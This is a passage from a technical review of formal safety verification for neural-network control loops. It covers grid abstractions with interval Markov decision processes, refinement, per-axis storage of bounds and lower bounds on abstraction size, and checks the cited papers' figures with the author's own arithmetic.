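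To find the worst average, the program sorts the successors by value. It gives each one its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the successor of lowest value and filling each to its upper bound, until the total is 1. Suppose three successors have the values 0, 0.5 and 1, with the probability intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6. The first successor gets 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, which brings it to its upper bound, and the second gets the other 0.1. The worst average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45. Starting with the highest value instead gives the best average, 0.75 (author's own arithmetic).

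Each round sorts up to N successors for each of N cells and |A| actions, so the work grows as |A| N² log N. The final result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each cell. Adams and colleagues label a cell "yes" if the lower bound is at least 0.95 and "no" if the upper bound is below 0.95. All other cells remain undecided.

### Splitting only the cells that matter

Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid and refine it. After each solution, they score every cell by multiplying the gap between the upper and lower bounds on its success probability by the total width of the probability intervals on transitions into it. A high score means that the cell's own outcome is uncertain and that it makes the outcomes of other cells uncertain. The printed formula mistakenly subtracts the upper bound from the lower, which would make every score negative or zero and rank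 the most certain cells first.

The program splits a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells, each along one axis. It picks the axis along which the linear bounds on the network stretch the cell most, because splitting there shrinks the set of predictions most. Then it recomputes the bounds and solves the model again.

In the three-dimensional example, a car has to overtake a stationary obstacle and reach a target area. The state is the car's position and orientation, and each of the seven actions switches to a controller that steers towards a particular orientation. The refinement left large cells in most places and concentrated small ones at critical spots such as the corners of the obstacle. The final model had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

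### Two, three and five dimensions

All three experiments ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The equivalent intervals per axis are the nth root of the number of cells, and the last column applies the memory formula above. Both are this report's calculations. Adams and colleagues don't say how much memory their program used.

| n | Cells | Equivalent intervals per axis | Actions | Hidden layers × neurons | Time | Memory if every bound is stored |
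|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 39 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 65 s | 0.14 GB |
| 3 | about 10,000 | 22 | 7 | 4 × 50 | 36 min | 11 GB |
| 5 | about 15,000 | 7 | 3 | 5 × 100 | 2 h | 11 GB |

Both larger models would have filled about two thirds of the computer's memory. A uniform grid for the car would have had about 50,000 cells, five times as many as the refined grid. It would therefore have had 25 times as many pairs and needed 280 GB (author's own arithmetic). Without refinement, this problem would not have fitted on the machine unless the program stored the bounds more compactly.

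The sentence that gives the car's cell count is ambiguous. The 10,000 could refer to the uniform grid, in which case the refined model had only 2,000 cells. The running time makes this reading less likely, because each combination of two cells and an action would then have taken 7 to 11 times as long as in the other two experiments (author's own arithmetic).

Running time follows the number of cell pairs more closely than the number of cells. The five-dimensional model has 10 times as many cells as the two-dimensional one, but 75 times as many combinations of two cells and an action, and it took 111 times as long. Building the successive models took an hour and a half of the two hours.

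The five-dimensional experiment covers a small region. Two variables run from −2 to 2, but the other three run only from −0.4 to 0.4. If all five ran from −2 to 2 with cells of the same size, the model would have 125 times as many cells, or 1.9 million, and storing every bound would take 169 terabytes (calculated for this report).

The printed noise level doesn't fit the result of this experiment. Adams and colleagues give a variance of 0.05 on every axis, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22. Even from a prediction in the exact centre of the region, this noise would push at least one of the three short variables out of range with probability 0.20, so no starting state outside the goal could succeed with a probability above 0.80. Yet they report that a large part of the region succeeds almost always. That result is possible if 0.05 is the standard deviation (this report's own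 arithmetic).

### A pendulum on a cart

*Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, applies the same method and reports the time taken by each stage. The system has four state variables and three modes. A conventional controller keeps the pendulum upright in every mode, while a constant extra input pushes the cart right, left or not at all, depending on the mode. Three neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, learned how the loop behaves in these modes.

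The uniform grid has 16 × 16 × 10 × 10 = 25,600 cells. The thesis also gives a figure of 76,800 states, which counts each cell once per mode. Storing every bound would take about 31 GB (author's own calculation), and the computer had eight cores and 252 GiB of memory.

| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the networks | 382 s | 7% |
| Computing transition probabilities | 4,220 s | 79% |
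| Choosing an action for every cell and time step | 748 s | 14% |

For Julian and Kochenderfer's mountain car, bounding the network took almost all the time. Here it took 7%, because the program bounds the network once per cell and mode but computes transition probabilities for every pair of cells. A fifth axis with ten intervals would raise the time for bounding the networks to about an hour and the time for computing transition probabilities to almost five days (author's arithmetic).

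The proofs failed. In a first test, on a smaller region with the same number of cells, the controller only had to balance the pendulum and bring the system into a target area within 2 seconds. For a slice of 256 cells, ten Voorde estimated each cell's success rate by simulating from 2,048 starting points. Many cells had a rate at or near 1, but the method confirmed none of them.

In the second test, the program could switch between the three modes, but it again confirmed no cell in the slice. The controller it produced had a success rate of at most 0.38 in simulations, and its choice of mode looked random. This may be because the available actions tie when almost every guaranteed probability is zero.

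The cells were too coarse for this system. In the second test, each cell spans 0.96 radians per second of angular velocity, which spreads the next angle over roughly 0.096 radians in a 0.1-second time step. This already exceeds the 0.08-radian width of an angle cell. The standard deviation of the noise was only 1% to 3% of the cell widths, so most bounds must have been close to 0 and 1, as in the first row of the noise table (author's own arithmetic).

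### Storing bounds per axis

Mathiesen and colleagues remove the N² from the memory requirement. If the noise is independent on each axis, the probability of landing in a cell is a product of one factor per axis, as in step 4 above. Their program stores bounds on these factors and never multiplies them out. For each starting cell and action, it stores a lower and an upper bound for every interval on every axis, or n × m pairs of bounds instead of m^n.

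Seven intervals on each of five axes give 35 pairs instead of 16,807. For three actions, this reduces the memory from 13.6 GB to 28 MB (author's own arithmetic).

Keeping the factors separate also gives tighter results. Suppose a machine has two variables, each of which will be either low or high after the next step, and it fails if both are high or both are low. Each variable's probability of being high is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the bounds gives each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. An ordinary IMDP then allows a failure probability of 0.68, with 0.34 for each of the two failures and 0.16 for each of the other outcomes. Two independent variables cannot produce these probabilities, and their true worst case is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 (author's own arithmetic).

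Finding the true worst case is hard in general, because it requires minimizing or maximizing a product of unknowns. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore handle one axis at a time, using the sorting method described above. In the example, this lets the worst-case probability of the second variable depend on the outcome of the first, which gives a failure probability of 0.60. They prove that their bounds are valid and never looser than those of the corresponding IMDP.

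For a four-dimensional linear model of a building's climate control, the average guaranteed probability of staying safe rose from 0.090 with the 2022 method to 0.263 on the same grid of 1,225 cells.

Although this saves memory, solving still requires the program to go through all m^n combinations of intervals for every starting cell, so the work per round grows as |A| N² log m, barely less than before.

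### Less memory, but long solution times

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with the 2022 method, without its refinement, on the same grids, using 12 processor cores and 200 GB of memory. Two of the four systems in the table use learned dynamics. The cart-pole model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the car model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here takes its features from a neural network. The times are for building the model and for solving it over ten steps.

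| System | n | Cells | Memory, bounds per axis | Memory, bounds per pair | Time, bounds per axis | Time, bounds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 25,600 | 0.35 GB | 14.3 GB | 14 s + 20 s | 337 s + 31 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 192,000 | 0.61 GB | 1.6 GB | 236 s + 551 s | 42,326 s + 4 s |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 0.24 GB | 1.1 TB needed | 9 s + 360 s | out of memory |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 70 TB needed | 66 s + 13,904 s | not finished in 24 h |

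For the neural cart-pole, the total time fell from almost 12 hours to 13 minutes. All of this gain came from building the model 179 times as fast, since solving it took 147 times as long. The cart-pole is the only neural dynamics model in the work of Mathiesen and colleagues, and it is an exception to their statement that their solution times are comparable to those of the older method or shorter.

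The older method also needed far less memory for the cart-pole than the formula gives, 1.6 GB instead of 1.2 terabytes. The program presumably stored only the nonzero bounds. Far from the predicted next state, the probability is too small for the computer's number format and becomes zero. At 16 bytes per pair of bounds, 1.6 GB is enough for about 260 successors per cell and action, or 0.14% of the grid (author's arithmetic). The N² in the memory formula is therefore a worst case, which applies when the noise is wide compared with the region. The car's model was much closer to this worst case, using 14.3 GB out of a possible 73 GB.

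The cart-pole bounds give little information about safety. The guaranteed probability of staying in the region for ten steps averages 0.004, and the gap to the upper bound averages 0.76. One reason is that the velocity ranges are so wide. The pole's angle runs from −0.42 to 0.42 radians, but both velocities run from −34 to 34, in 20 intervals of 3.4. A single cell can therefore contain both a pole at rest and a pole that turns through 0.42 radians in an eighth of a second. The exact velocity limit, 34.028235, may be a rescaled placeholder, because it has the same digits as the largest single-precision number, which OpenAI Gym used to mark an unlimited velocity.

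The six- and seven-dimensional systems have no neural network and no choice of action. At each step, a variable's new value is 0.7 times its current value minus a tenth of one neighbouring variable. Errors in such a system shrink over time, as the third section showed for Lipschitz constants below 1, and eight intervals per axis are enough for average guaranteed probabilities of 0.958 in six dimensions and 0.952 in seven.

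The printed noise level is again too high for these results. With a variance of 0.1, the six-dimensional system would stay in the region for ten steps with a probability of at most 0.91 even from the best starting state, but the reported average is higher. A standard deviation of 0.1 would fit (author's own arithmetic).

From six to seven dimensions, the number of cells grew 8-fold, the memory 10-fold and the solution time 39-fold. If these trends continued, an eighth dimension would need only about 23 GB but more than six days (author's own arithmetic), so solution time would become the limit before memory when bounds are stored per axis.

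### What the new storage rules out

Storing bounds per axis requires a full grid, in which every interval on an axis extends across the whole region. Refinement as in the 2022 method splits individual cells, which breaks this structure, so Mathiesen and colleagues had to leave out a published refinement step for the car. An analyst currently has to choose between per-axis storage and this kind of refinement. Per-axis storage also requires the noise to be independent across the grid's axes, although a weighted mixture of several independent noise models can represent some forms of dependence.

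Storing transition probabilities as intervals can take more memory than storing them as single values. SySCoRe, a competing tool, builds ordinary Markov decision processes, without intervals. On a two-dimensional parking problem over 100 steps, it needed 360,000 cells and 115 MB to reach an average error of 0.006. The per-axis method reached 0.007 with only 22,500 cells but used 938 MB, about eight times as much memory. SySCoRe needed four times as many cells along each axis. In four dimensions, the same ratio would mean 256 times as many cells in total (author's own arithmetic), so Mathiesen and colleagues expect their per-axis method to scale better. They couldn't test this because SySCoRe supports grids only in two dimensions.

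### Faster solvers

Parallel hardware can shorten the solution time. Mathiesen and colleagues use IntervalMDP.jl, their own parallel solver for IMDPs, and compare it with IMPaCT, a tool that also builds the models from equations of motion but couldn't process the neural cart-pole. Recent work has run this kind of value iteration on graphics processors, although Mathiesen and colleagues ran their experiments on CPUs.

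Because the work grows with the square of the number of cells, a solver 100 times as fast can handle only 10 times as many cells in the same time. With eight intervals per axis, that allows 1.1 more dimensions (author's own arithmetic).

Across these three studies, the neural dynamics model with the most state variables is still the one from 2022, which has five variables and a grid of about 15,000 cells. The largest grid for a neural dynamics model has 192,000 cells and is for the cart-pole, which has four state variables.

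## Whether exponential growth can be avoided

Faster solvers and more compact storage each make only about one more state dimension feasible, because the number of cells still grows as m^n. However, cells of another shape might work better than uniform boxes.

Suppose that two states in the same cell may differ by at most d in any variable. A cell of any shape then fits into a box with sides of length d, so its volume is at most d^n. Filling a region of volume 1 therefore takes at least d^(−n) cells, and a uniform grid achieves this number. If d instead limits the straight-line distance between states, cubes are wasteful, because a ball has the largest volume for its diameter. With d = 0.1 in six dimensions, a region of volume 1 needs at least 12.4 million cells of any shape, compared with 216 million cubes (author's own arithmetic). Better shapes can therefore reduce the number of cells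 by at most a factor of about 17, while halving d multiplies both numbers by 64.

This covering argument assumes that every cell has to be small. It doesn't show how accurately a model of N cells can follow the system over several steps, which also depends on the edges of the graph. In December 2025, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer proved a formal result on this trade-off between size and accuracy, and wrote that decades of earlier research had not produced one.

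### Cells as a code for trajectories

Their theory treats an abstraction as a form of lossy compression. A random starting state produces a trajectory of l states. The encoder outputs only the cell in which the trajectory starts. The decoder looks up that cell in the graph and returns every path of l cells that begins there. The real trajectory lies in one of these paths, but the decoder can't determine which.

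The rate is the logarithm of the number of cells. The distortion measures how far the decoder's answer can be from the real trajectory. For each trajectory, the worst-case error is the squared distance, averaged over the l states, between the real states and the sequence the graph allows that deviates most from them. The distortion D is the mean of this error over all starting states.

One of the paper's examples has a single variable between 0 and 1, the rule x' = x² and five cells of width 0.2. From x = 0.7 the system moves to 0.49. The graph only places the start between 0.6 and 0.8 and, because that cell has edges to three cells, the next state between 0.2 and 0.8. Values in these ranges differ from the true ones by at most 0.1 at the start and 0.31 after one step, so the largest mean squared deviation is (0.01 + 0.096)/2 = 0.053 (author's own arithmetic).

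The proof applies the covering argument to whole trajectories. A trajectory of l states in n variables is a point in a space with n × l dimensions, but its starting state determines the rest, so the real trajectories form only an n-dimensional surface in that space. In the example, this surface is the parabola x' = x², and the decoder's answers are five rectangles that cover it. With fewer cells, each answer must cover a larger piece of the surface. A classical bound from compression theory adds a term for the distance between a trajectory and the centre of its set.

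In its relaxed form, the result is

N ≥ C × D^(−n/2)

where N is the number of cells. The constant C depends on the dimension, the horizon, the distribution of starting states and some properties of the dynamics, but not on D. Since D is a squared distance, the natural measure of error is its square root. Halving this error divides D by 4 and multiplies the minimum number of cells by 2^n.

The table applies the full theorem to the simplest possible system, x' = x, whose state never changes. The starting states fill a cube with sides of length 1. For this system the minimum is the same for every horizon. The author calculated all the figures, and those for the grid ignore rounding to whole intervals.

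| State dimension | Minimum cells, error 0.1 | Minimum cells, error 0.05 | Uniform grid, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 174 | 117 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 75,000 | 54,000 |
| 6 | 800,000 | 51 million | 43 million |

In six dimensions the grid needs 53 times as many cells as the lower bound. Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by 64, so even a partition that reached the bound would need somewhat more cells at half the error than the grid needs at the original error.

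### Two tests of the bound

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer compared the bound with the best possible abstraction for the doubling map, a chaotic system with one variable that doubles x and drops the whole-number part. They calculated the optimum exactly, and a uniform grid reaches it when the number of cells is a suitable multiple. The bound was about half the optimal distortion. Because distortion here falls with the square of the number of cells, the best abstraction needs only about 1.4 times the minimum number of cells implied by the bound.

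This close match relies on a constant that the researchers recommend as an approximation for large numbers of cells. The constant they prove valid for any number of cells gives a bound 341 times lower for trajectories of five states (this report's calculation).

Their other test used a nonlinear system with three variables and uniform grids with 10 to 100 intervals per axis. The distortion was generally about 100 times the bound, which they take as a sign of how wasteful uniform grids may be. Some of the gap could instead come from a loose bound, since nobody knows the optimum for this system. For a three-dimensional system that never moves, a uniform grid's distortion is only about 3 times the bound (author's own arithmetic), so most of the factor of 100 relates to the dynamics, not the shape of the cells.

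### Which loops it covers

The theorem applies to deterministic systems without free inputs. This includes a loop with a fixed learned controller, whose next state depends on x alone, as long as the loop never leaves the region under study. The theorem still applies if the controller jumps between control actions. It also covers cells of any shape and size, including overlapping ones, so splitting cells selectively can't get below the bound.

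The minimum number of cells also depends on the set of starting states. If these are spread evenly over a box, the minimum is proportional to the box's volume, so making the box a tenth as wide on every axis makes the minimum 10^n times smaller. This fits the mountain car search by Jin and colleagues, which began from a tiny interval.

The theorem does not cover neural dynamics models with noise or problems in which a program still has to choose the actions. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave inputs to future work, and no direct extension of their bound seems to have appeared since. The nearest later work is *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), which also uses rate-distortion theory, in this case to build coarser or finer abstractions of decision processes with actions. *Adaptive state-action abstractions* also gives conditions under which average distortion can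 be used to assess the worst case.

The constant C can be very small. In the relaxed bound, it shrinks as the horizon grows, exponentially if the Lipschitz constant L is above 1. For L = 1.2, trajectories of ten states, six variables and an error of 0.1, the relaxed bound requires less than one cell, which every abstraction satisfies. It exceeds 10^7 cells only once the error is below about 0.002 (author's own arithmetic). Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer write that this version confirms exponential growth for any system and any finite horizon. That is true for small enough errors, but they may have to be far smaller than anyone needs.

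The weakness comes from the relaxation. A loop that stretches differences should need more cells, not fewer, and the full theorem contains an entropy term that grows with the stretching. The relaxed version drops this growth but still divides by a worst-case constant.

For piecewise linear loops, such as a ReLU controller with a linear plant, the relaxed minimum is divided by M^l, where M is the number of linear pieces. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons can have 56 pieces. For trajectories of five states (l = 5), the minimum is then divided by 56^5, or about 550 million, compared with a purely linear loop (author's own arithmetic). If the network's output is continuous, the analyst can use either this version or the one with L, whichever gives the higher minimum. The number of pieces matters less as partitions become very fine, but such partitions need at least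 M^l cells.

### Safety with two cells

A small distortion means that the model follows the system closely on average, but a safety proof may need much less. Suppose again that x' = x, and that the state space is divided into two cells, the bad states and all others. Neither cell has an edge to the other, so the graph proves that every start outside the bad set is safe for all time. This proof needs only two cells in any dimension, whereas an error of 0.1 in six dimensions requires at least 800,000 cells.

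The same is true of every safe deterministic loop. Let one cell contain all states that the loop can reach from the given starting states, and let the other contain the rest. No edge leaves the first cell, and it contains no bad state, so the two-cell graph proves the loop safe. But describing the first cell exactly means solving the original problem. A grid avoids this difficulty by using cells simple enough that a program can compute their edges one at a time, but it needs many more of them.

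So no lower bound on the number of cells can show by itself that safety proofs require a lot of computation in high dimensions. The computation might instead go into finding the right cells.

### Rings around an equilibrium

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer give an example of such cells. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. V decreases along every trajectory, as the energy of a swinging pendulum does under friction. A system is exponentially stable if it approaches its equilibrium at least as fast as some decaying exponential. Such a system has a Lyapunov function whose value at each step is at most a times its previous value, for some constant a < 1.

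If V is scaled to be at most 1 in the region under study, the region can be divided into N rings and one last cell inside them. The first ring contains the states with V between a and 1, the second those with V between a² and a, and so on, and the last cell contains all states with V up to a^N. Each step moves the system at least one ring inward until it reaches the last cell, so the graph has edges only from outer to inner cells, plus one from the last cell to itself. It has N + 1 cells regardless of the number of variables. If every state in the region is within r of the equilibrium, the distortion approaches at most 4a^N r² as the horizon grows, and increasing N makes this bound as small as desired.

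This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound holds for a fixed, finite horizon. Suppose that six variables each shrink by 10% per step and that the starting states fill a ball of radius 1. The squared distance from the centre is then a Lyapunov function with a = 0.81. For an error of 0.1, the full theorem gives these minimum sizes (author's own arithmetic):

| States in the trajectory | Minimum number of cells |
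|---|---|
| 10 | 410,000 |
| 100 | 605 |
| 850 or more | no restriction |

The paper's formula for the rings guarantees an error of 0.1 with 41 cells, but only for trajectories of about 17,500 states or more. A ring records how far the state is from the equilibrium but not which side it is on, so the prediction for the early steps can be wrong by the whole width of the region. Averaging over a long trajectory makes these errors count for little, because the system is near the equilibrium after 40 steps and stays there.

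For some safety questions the direction doesn't matter. The pendulum loop from the third section, with θ' = θ + 0.1ω and ω' = −θ, has the Lyapunov function

V = 2θ² + 2θω + 0.8ω²

which falls by at least 21% at every step. The largest angle in the ellipse V ≤ 0.0675 is exactly 0.3, the angle at which the pendulum counts as fallen. So a pendulum that starts in this ellipse never falls, and a partition into the ellipse and everything else proves it (author's own calculation). The boxes drawn in that section kept growing, so they could not prove this.

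Rings do poorly when the bad states lie on one side. If an obstacle touches any part of the fifth ring, the search marks every ring outside that one, including starting states from which the system would pass the obstacle at a safe distance.

The method also requires a known V. For a linear loop, a few lines of algebra produce it. With a neural network in the loop, the analyst has to find a candidate and then prove that it decreases at every state in an n-dimensional region. A program that proves this by dividing the region into boxes faces the same growth in the number of cells. The method also requires the loop to settle, which rules out tasks such as keeping a ball bouncing.

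### A bound on what any algorithm must look up

For noisy systems, a related lower bound is much older. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, studied the computation of the lowest expected cost from every starting state, when a cost that arises one step later counts only α times as much, with α below 1. The state has n variables and the control has m, all between 0 and 1. An algorithm can ask for the cost of any state and control, and for the probability density of any next state. It doesn't know these functions otherwise, except that they are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant. To compute the cost within an error ε for every such problem, it has to make at least

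C / ((1 − α)² ε)^(2n+m)

queries for some constant C. If the system also forgets its starting state quickly, in a sense they make precise, (1 − α) replaces (1 − α)².

With a fixed controller, m drops out and the exponent is 2n. Halving the error then multiplies the number of queries by 16 for two state variables, 256 for four and 4,096 for six. The factor of 2 in the exponent arises because the density depends on both the current and the next state. For the same reason, an IMDP has up to N² transitions.

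An earlier paper, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, shows the argument for one variable and no control:

1. Let the next state be uniformly random between 0 and 1, whatever the current state, and let the cost equal the state. Draw all pairs of current and next state as a unit square and cut it into small squares with sides of length δ.

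2. If the algorithm makes too few queries, many columns contain plenty of small squares in which it never asked for the density.

3. In each column, sort these squares by next state. Raise the density slightly on the lower half of them, by a pyramid of height δ/2 on each square, and reduce it in the same way on the upper half. The total probability stays at 1 and the density still changes gradually.

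4. Low next states are now more likely, so the expected cost falls by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α). The algorithm has received exactly the same answers as before and must return the same result for both problems. If their costs differ by more than 2ε, the result is wrong for at least one of them.

Choosing δ in proportion to (1 − α)ε makes the difference large enough, so the number of queries has to grow with the number of small squares, 1/δ².

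For systems in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly, the 1988 paper also gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to a constant factor. The algorithm solves the problem on a coarse grid, uses the result as a first guess on a grid twice as fine, and repeats. Each grid takes four times as much work as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add a third to the work on the finest (author's own arithmetic).

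Measuring the error on average instead of in the worst state doesn't help, since Chow and Tsitsiklis prove the same bounds for average error. More smoothness might help, since they expect a lower exponent if the second or higher derivatives are bounded too. They had also claimed that the bounds apply to finding a nearly optimal controller, but in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007) they explain that their short argument for this is insufficient, though the claim is most likely true.

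These results count queries rather than cells, and they assume a smooth probability density, which a deterministic loop doesn't have. They therefore don't settle the question Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer studied, though they fit noisy neural dynamics models more closely.

The exponential lower bound applies to algorithms that learn about the system only by looking up single values and that have to succeed on every problem in the class. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the exponential growth unavoidable and the bound valid for any possible algorithm. This is too strong for a neural network, because an analyst who has the network's weights knows the whole function, and tools such as ReluVal use this knowledge. Access to the problem also matters for finite models. According to *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*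 (2017), the data structures that reduce computation are those that let an algorithm sample transitions immediately.

This growth occurs in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a standard problem of when to replace a bus engine, with mileage divided into 175 steps. With one engine, a pass over all states takes 61 microseconds. With three engines decided jointly, the model has 175³, or about 5.4 million, states, and the computation takes days.

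### Random states instead of a grid

In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1994) proposed replacing the grid with a random sample of states. He proved that this avoids exponential growth for a class of problems with finitely many actions. The algorithm estimates the value of any state from the values of the sampled states, weighting each by the probability density of moving to it. It is allowed to fail with a small probability, so the bound of Chow and Tsitsiklis doesn't apply.

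The proof that randomization avoids exponential growth covers only a narrow class of problems. *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) shows that of d state variables, only around log(d) may depend meaningfully on earlier states and actions. The rest must behave almost like fresh random numbers at every step, because the proof assumes that the probability density of the next state never exceeds some polynomial in d. If noise confines each variable to a tenth of its range, the density is about 10 on each axis and 10^d overall, which outgrows every polynomial.

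In a control loop, practically every variable depends on the previous state. A new position, for example, is the old position plus a small movement. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the range on each axis. For n variables, a random sample state then lies within two standard deviations of the predicted next state on every axis with probability 0.04^n. That is one sample in 390,000 for four variables and one in 244 million for six (author's own arithmetic), so a sample of practical size would usually contain no state near the prediction.

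Bray sees no meaningful practical difference between a good estimate for all states and one for 99.9999% of them. That is reasonable in economics, but a safety proof must also cover the remaining states.

An algorithm that plans from a single starting state can avoid the grid by simulating what may happen next. The computation it needs then grows with the horizon instead of the dimension. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a worst-case lower bound of about 2^H simulated transitions for a horizon of H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps.

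## Choosing cells more economically

A uniform grid puts cells of the same size next to an obstacle and in places where nothing can go wrong. Several methods keep a partition but use fewer cells, try fewer actions in each cell or store the transitions in less memory. If such a method divides the cost by S on a grid with m intervals per axis, the same computer can handle

log S / log m

additional state dimensions. The table gives this number for three savings (author's own arithmetic).

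| Saving | 10 intervals per axis | 30 intervals per axis | 100 intervals per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 100-fold | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10,000-fold | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |

The refinement by Adams and colleagues needed about a fifth as many cells for their car. If memory use grows with the number of pairs of cells, as it can when transition probabilities are stored, a 100-fold reduction in memory makes room for only half as many extra dimensions as the table shows.

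The formula assumes that the saving stays the same as the dimension rises, but some methods save on every axis. Suppose a method needs 100 times fewer cells in four dimensions because it needs 3.2 times fewer intervals per axis. With 9.5 intervals per axis instead of 30, a budget of 10^7 cells is enough for 7.2 dimensions, compared with 6.1 for a fixed 100-fold saving and 4.7 for the plain grid (author's own arithmetic). A result for one benchmark can't show whether a method lowers the growth rate of the cell count, as a saving per axis does, or only the constant factor, as a fixed saving does.

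### Splitting where a proof fails

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, start with large cells and let failed proofs decide which ones to split. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the controller on a coarse grid. As in the group's 2021 work, the network receives the borders of a cell and returns one action for the whole cell.

2. Build the graph outward from the starting cell and check the required property with a model checker.

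3. If the check fails, split the cells in which the property is violated.

4. Train the network again on the new partition, and repeat until every property holds.

Trainify halves a cell only along the variables that the property mentions, rather than along every axis. If the property is that the mountain car eventually reaches position 0.45, the program halves a cell along the position axis and leaves its velocity range unchanged. The cart-pole property limits the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the program splits a cell into 4 pieces instead of 16.

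This lowers the growth rate during refinement, but the initial grid still has cells on all n axes. The rule can also miss the cause of a false alarm. In the cruise control example from the third section, Trainify would narrow only the gap cells, which wouldn't remove the false crash. More training wouldn't help either, because that controller already brakes everywhere. The procedure would never end unless the initial grid had narrow enough speed cells.

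Trainify doesn't check whether a violation is spurious before it splits a cell. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training and checking, and report that the resulting controllers perform better.

To make a large graph easier to check, Trainify can also merge all cells that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. Whatever holds in the merged graph also holds in the original, but the merged graph may be too coarse to prove the property. The mountain car's goal mentions only position, so merging would remove velocity. Because the car has to rock back and forth, it passes the same position more than once. The merged graph therefore contains a loop that never reaches the hilltop, so it can't be used to prove that the car arrives (author's own reasoning).

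The tests covered three Gym problems and three other control tasks. Two of the other tasks, B1 and B2, are small nonlinear systems that have to reach a target region. In the third, Tora, a rotating arm has to stabilize a cart attached to a wall by a spring.

| Benchmark | n | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.2 s |
| B2 | 2 | 1.2 to 1.7 s |
| Mountain car | 2 | 5.9 to 29 s |
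| B1 | 2 | 3.8 to 89 s |
| Tora | 4 | 1,132 to 1,242 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3,266 s |

Trainify eventually proved every property. The paper doesn't give the number of cells or rounds, so the saving over a uniform grid is unknown. If the program processed cart-pole cells as fast as the group's 2021 search, about 670 per second, the average check covered about 2.2 million cells (this report's calculation).

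The two problems with four variables, the cart-pole and Tora, took more than 12 times as long per check as any problem with two, even though their properties only have to hold for a fixed number of time steps. The paper doesn't specify that number. The pendulum's angle limit, by contrast, holds for unlimited time.

Training on cells removes the time spent bounding the network. Enlarging the mountain car's controller from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised the time for the goal property from 27 to 29 seconds. With conventionally trained controllers, the time for Verisig 2.0, a tool that pushes sets of states through an ordinary network, rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. Training on cells reduces the work per cell but leaves the factor m^n unchanged.

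How much splitting can reduce the number of cells depends on where a proof requires small ones. If it requires them only along a flat boundary between safe and unsafe states, their number grows as m^(n−1) instead of m^n. This reduction by a factor of about m is equivalent to removing one dimension. Splitting helps more if the states that require small cells form a thin tube around a few trajectories, and hardly at all if they fill the space.

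### Merging boxes instead of building a graph

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* builds the grid into the network by adding a first layer that replaces each state variable with the lower and upper bounds of its interval. Training does not change this layer, so standard algorithms work without modification.

The paper's tool, BBReach, then follows a box of starting states over time. It cuts the box along the cell borders, runs the network once for each piece and computes a box of next states from each. A box no wider than a cell can cross a border on every axis, which splits it into 2^n pieces in n dimensions, or 64 in six. To limit the number of boxes, BBReach merges neighbouring ones if their sides nearly line up.

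In the tests, the number of boxes stayed small and stable with merging but rose rapidly without it. According to the paper, the number of reachable states can still explode in the worst case.

The next table covers all seven benchmarks. B3 to B5 are further small test systems, and ACC is adaptive cruise control. The numbers of starting cells were calculated for this report, assuming that cell borders lie at whole multiples of the cell width.

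| Benchmark | n | Cell width | Cells containing starting states | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 | 43 to 53 s |
| B2 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 9 to 12 s |
| B3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 s |
| B4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 to 2 s |
| B5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 to 14 s |
| Tora | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 112 to 133 s |
| ACC | 6 | 1 on two axes, 0.1 on four | 1 | 15 to 18 s |

BBReach verified all 28 controllers in these tests, four per benchmark. Polar verified 24 of their conventionally trained counterparts. Verisig 2.0 verified 11, partly because it doesn't support ReLU networks.

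The cruise control problem has three times as many variables as B1 but took about a third of the time. Its cells are much wider, and all its starting states fit into one of them. A starting set ten cells wide on each of the six axes would contain a million cells. The result shows that six variables are manageable from a tiny starting set, but not how the amount of computation grows with dimension.

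BBReach computes reachable states only up to a chosen time, so it also gives up the finite graph's guarantee for unlimited time.

### A linear rule in each cell

A controller that returns one action per cell needs many cells to imitate a smooth response. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, let the action vary linearly within a cell instead:

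a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

The network takes the borders of a cell as input and outputs the coefficients. After training, the tool LinCon extracts one linear rule per cell, and the network is no longer needed.

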